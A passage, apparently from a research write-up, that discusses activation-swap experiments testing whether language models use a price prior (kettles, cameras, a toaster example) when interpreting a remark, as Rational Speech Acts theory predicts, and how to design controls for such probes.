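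| Inaccurate | Changes the answer as RSA predicts | The model reasons soundly from a prior that differs from its stated one |
| Absent | Nothing to swap | The model doesn't recall the prices, which counts against a failure to combine them with the remark |

A swap that has no effect is convincing evidence that the model doesn't use the prior only if the swap changed the right activations. To check this, researchers could make the same swap while asking what kettles usually cost. If the model then gave camera prices but still interpreted the remark as before, there would be a much stronger case that it has the prior but doesn't use it to interpret the remark. It is harder to show that the model lacks the prior, because a better probe might find it.

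The toaster example's reasoning about prices may have led the models to use a prior that was already active, or to recall one that wasn't. Reading the activations with and without the example would show which.
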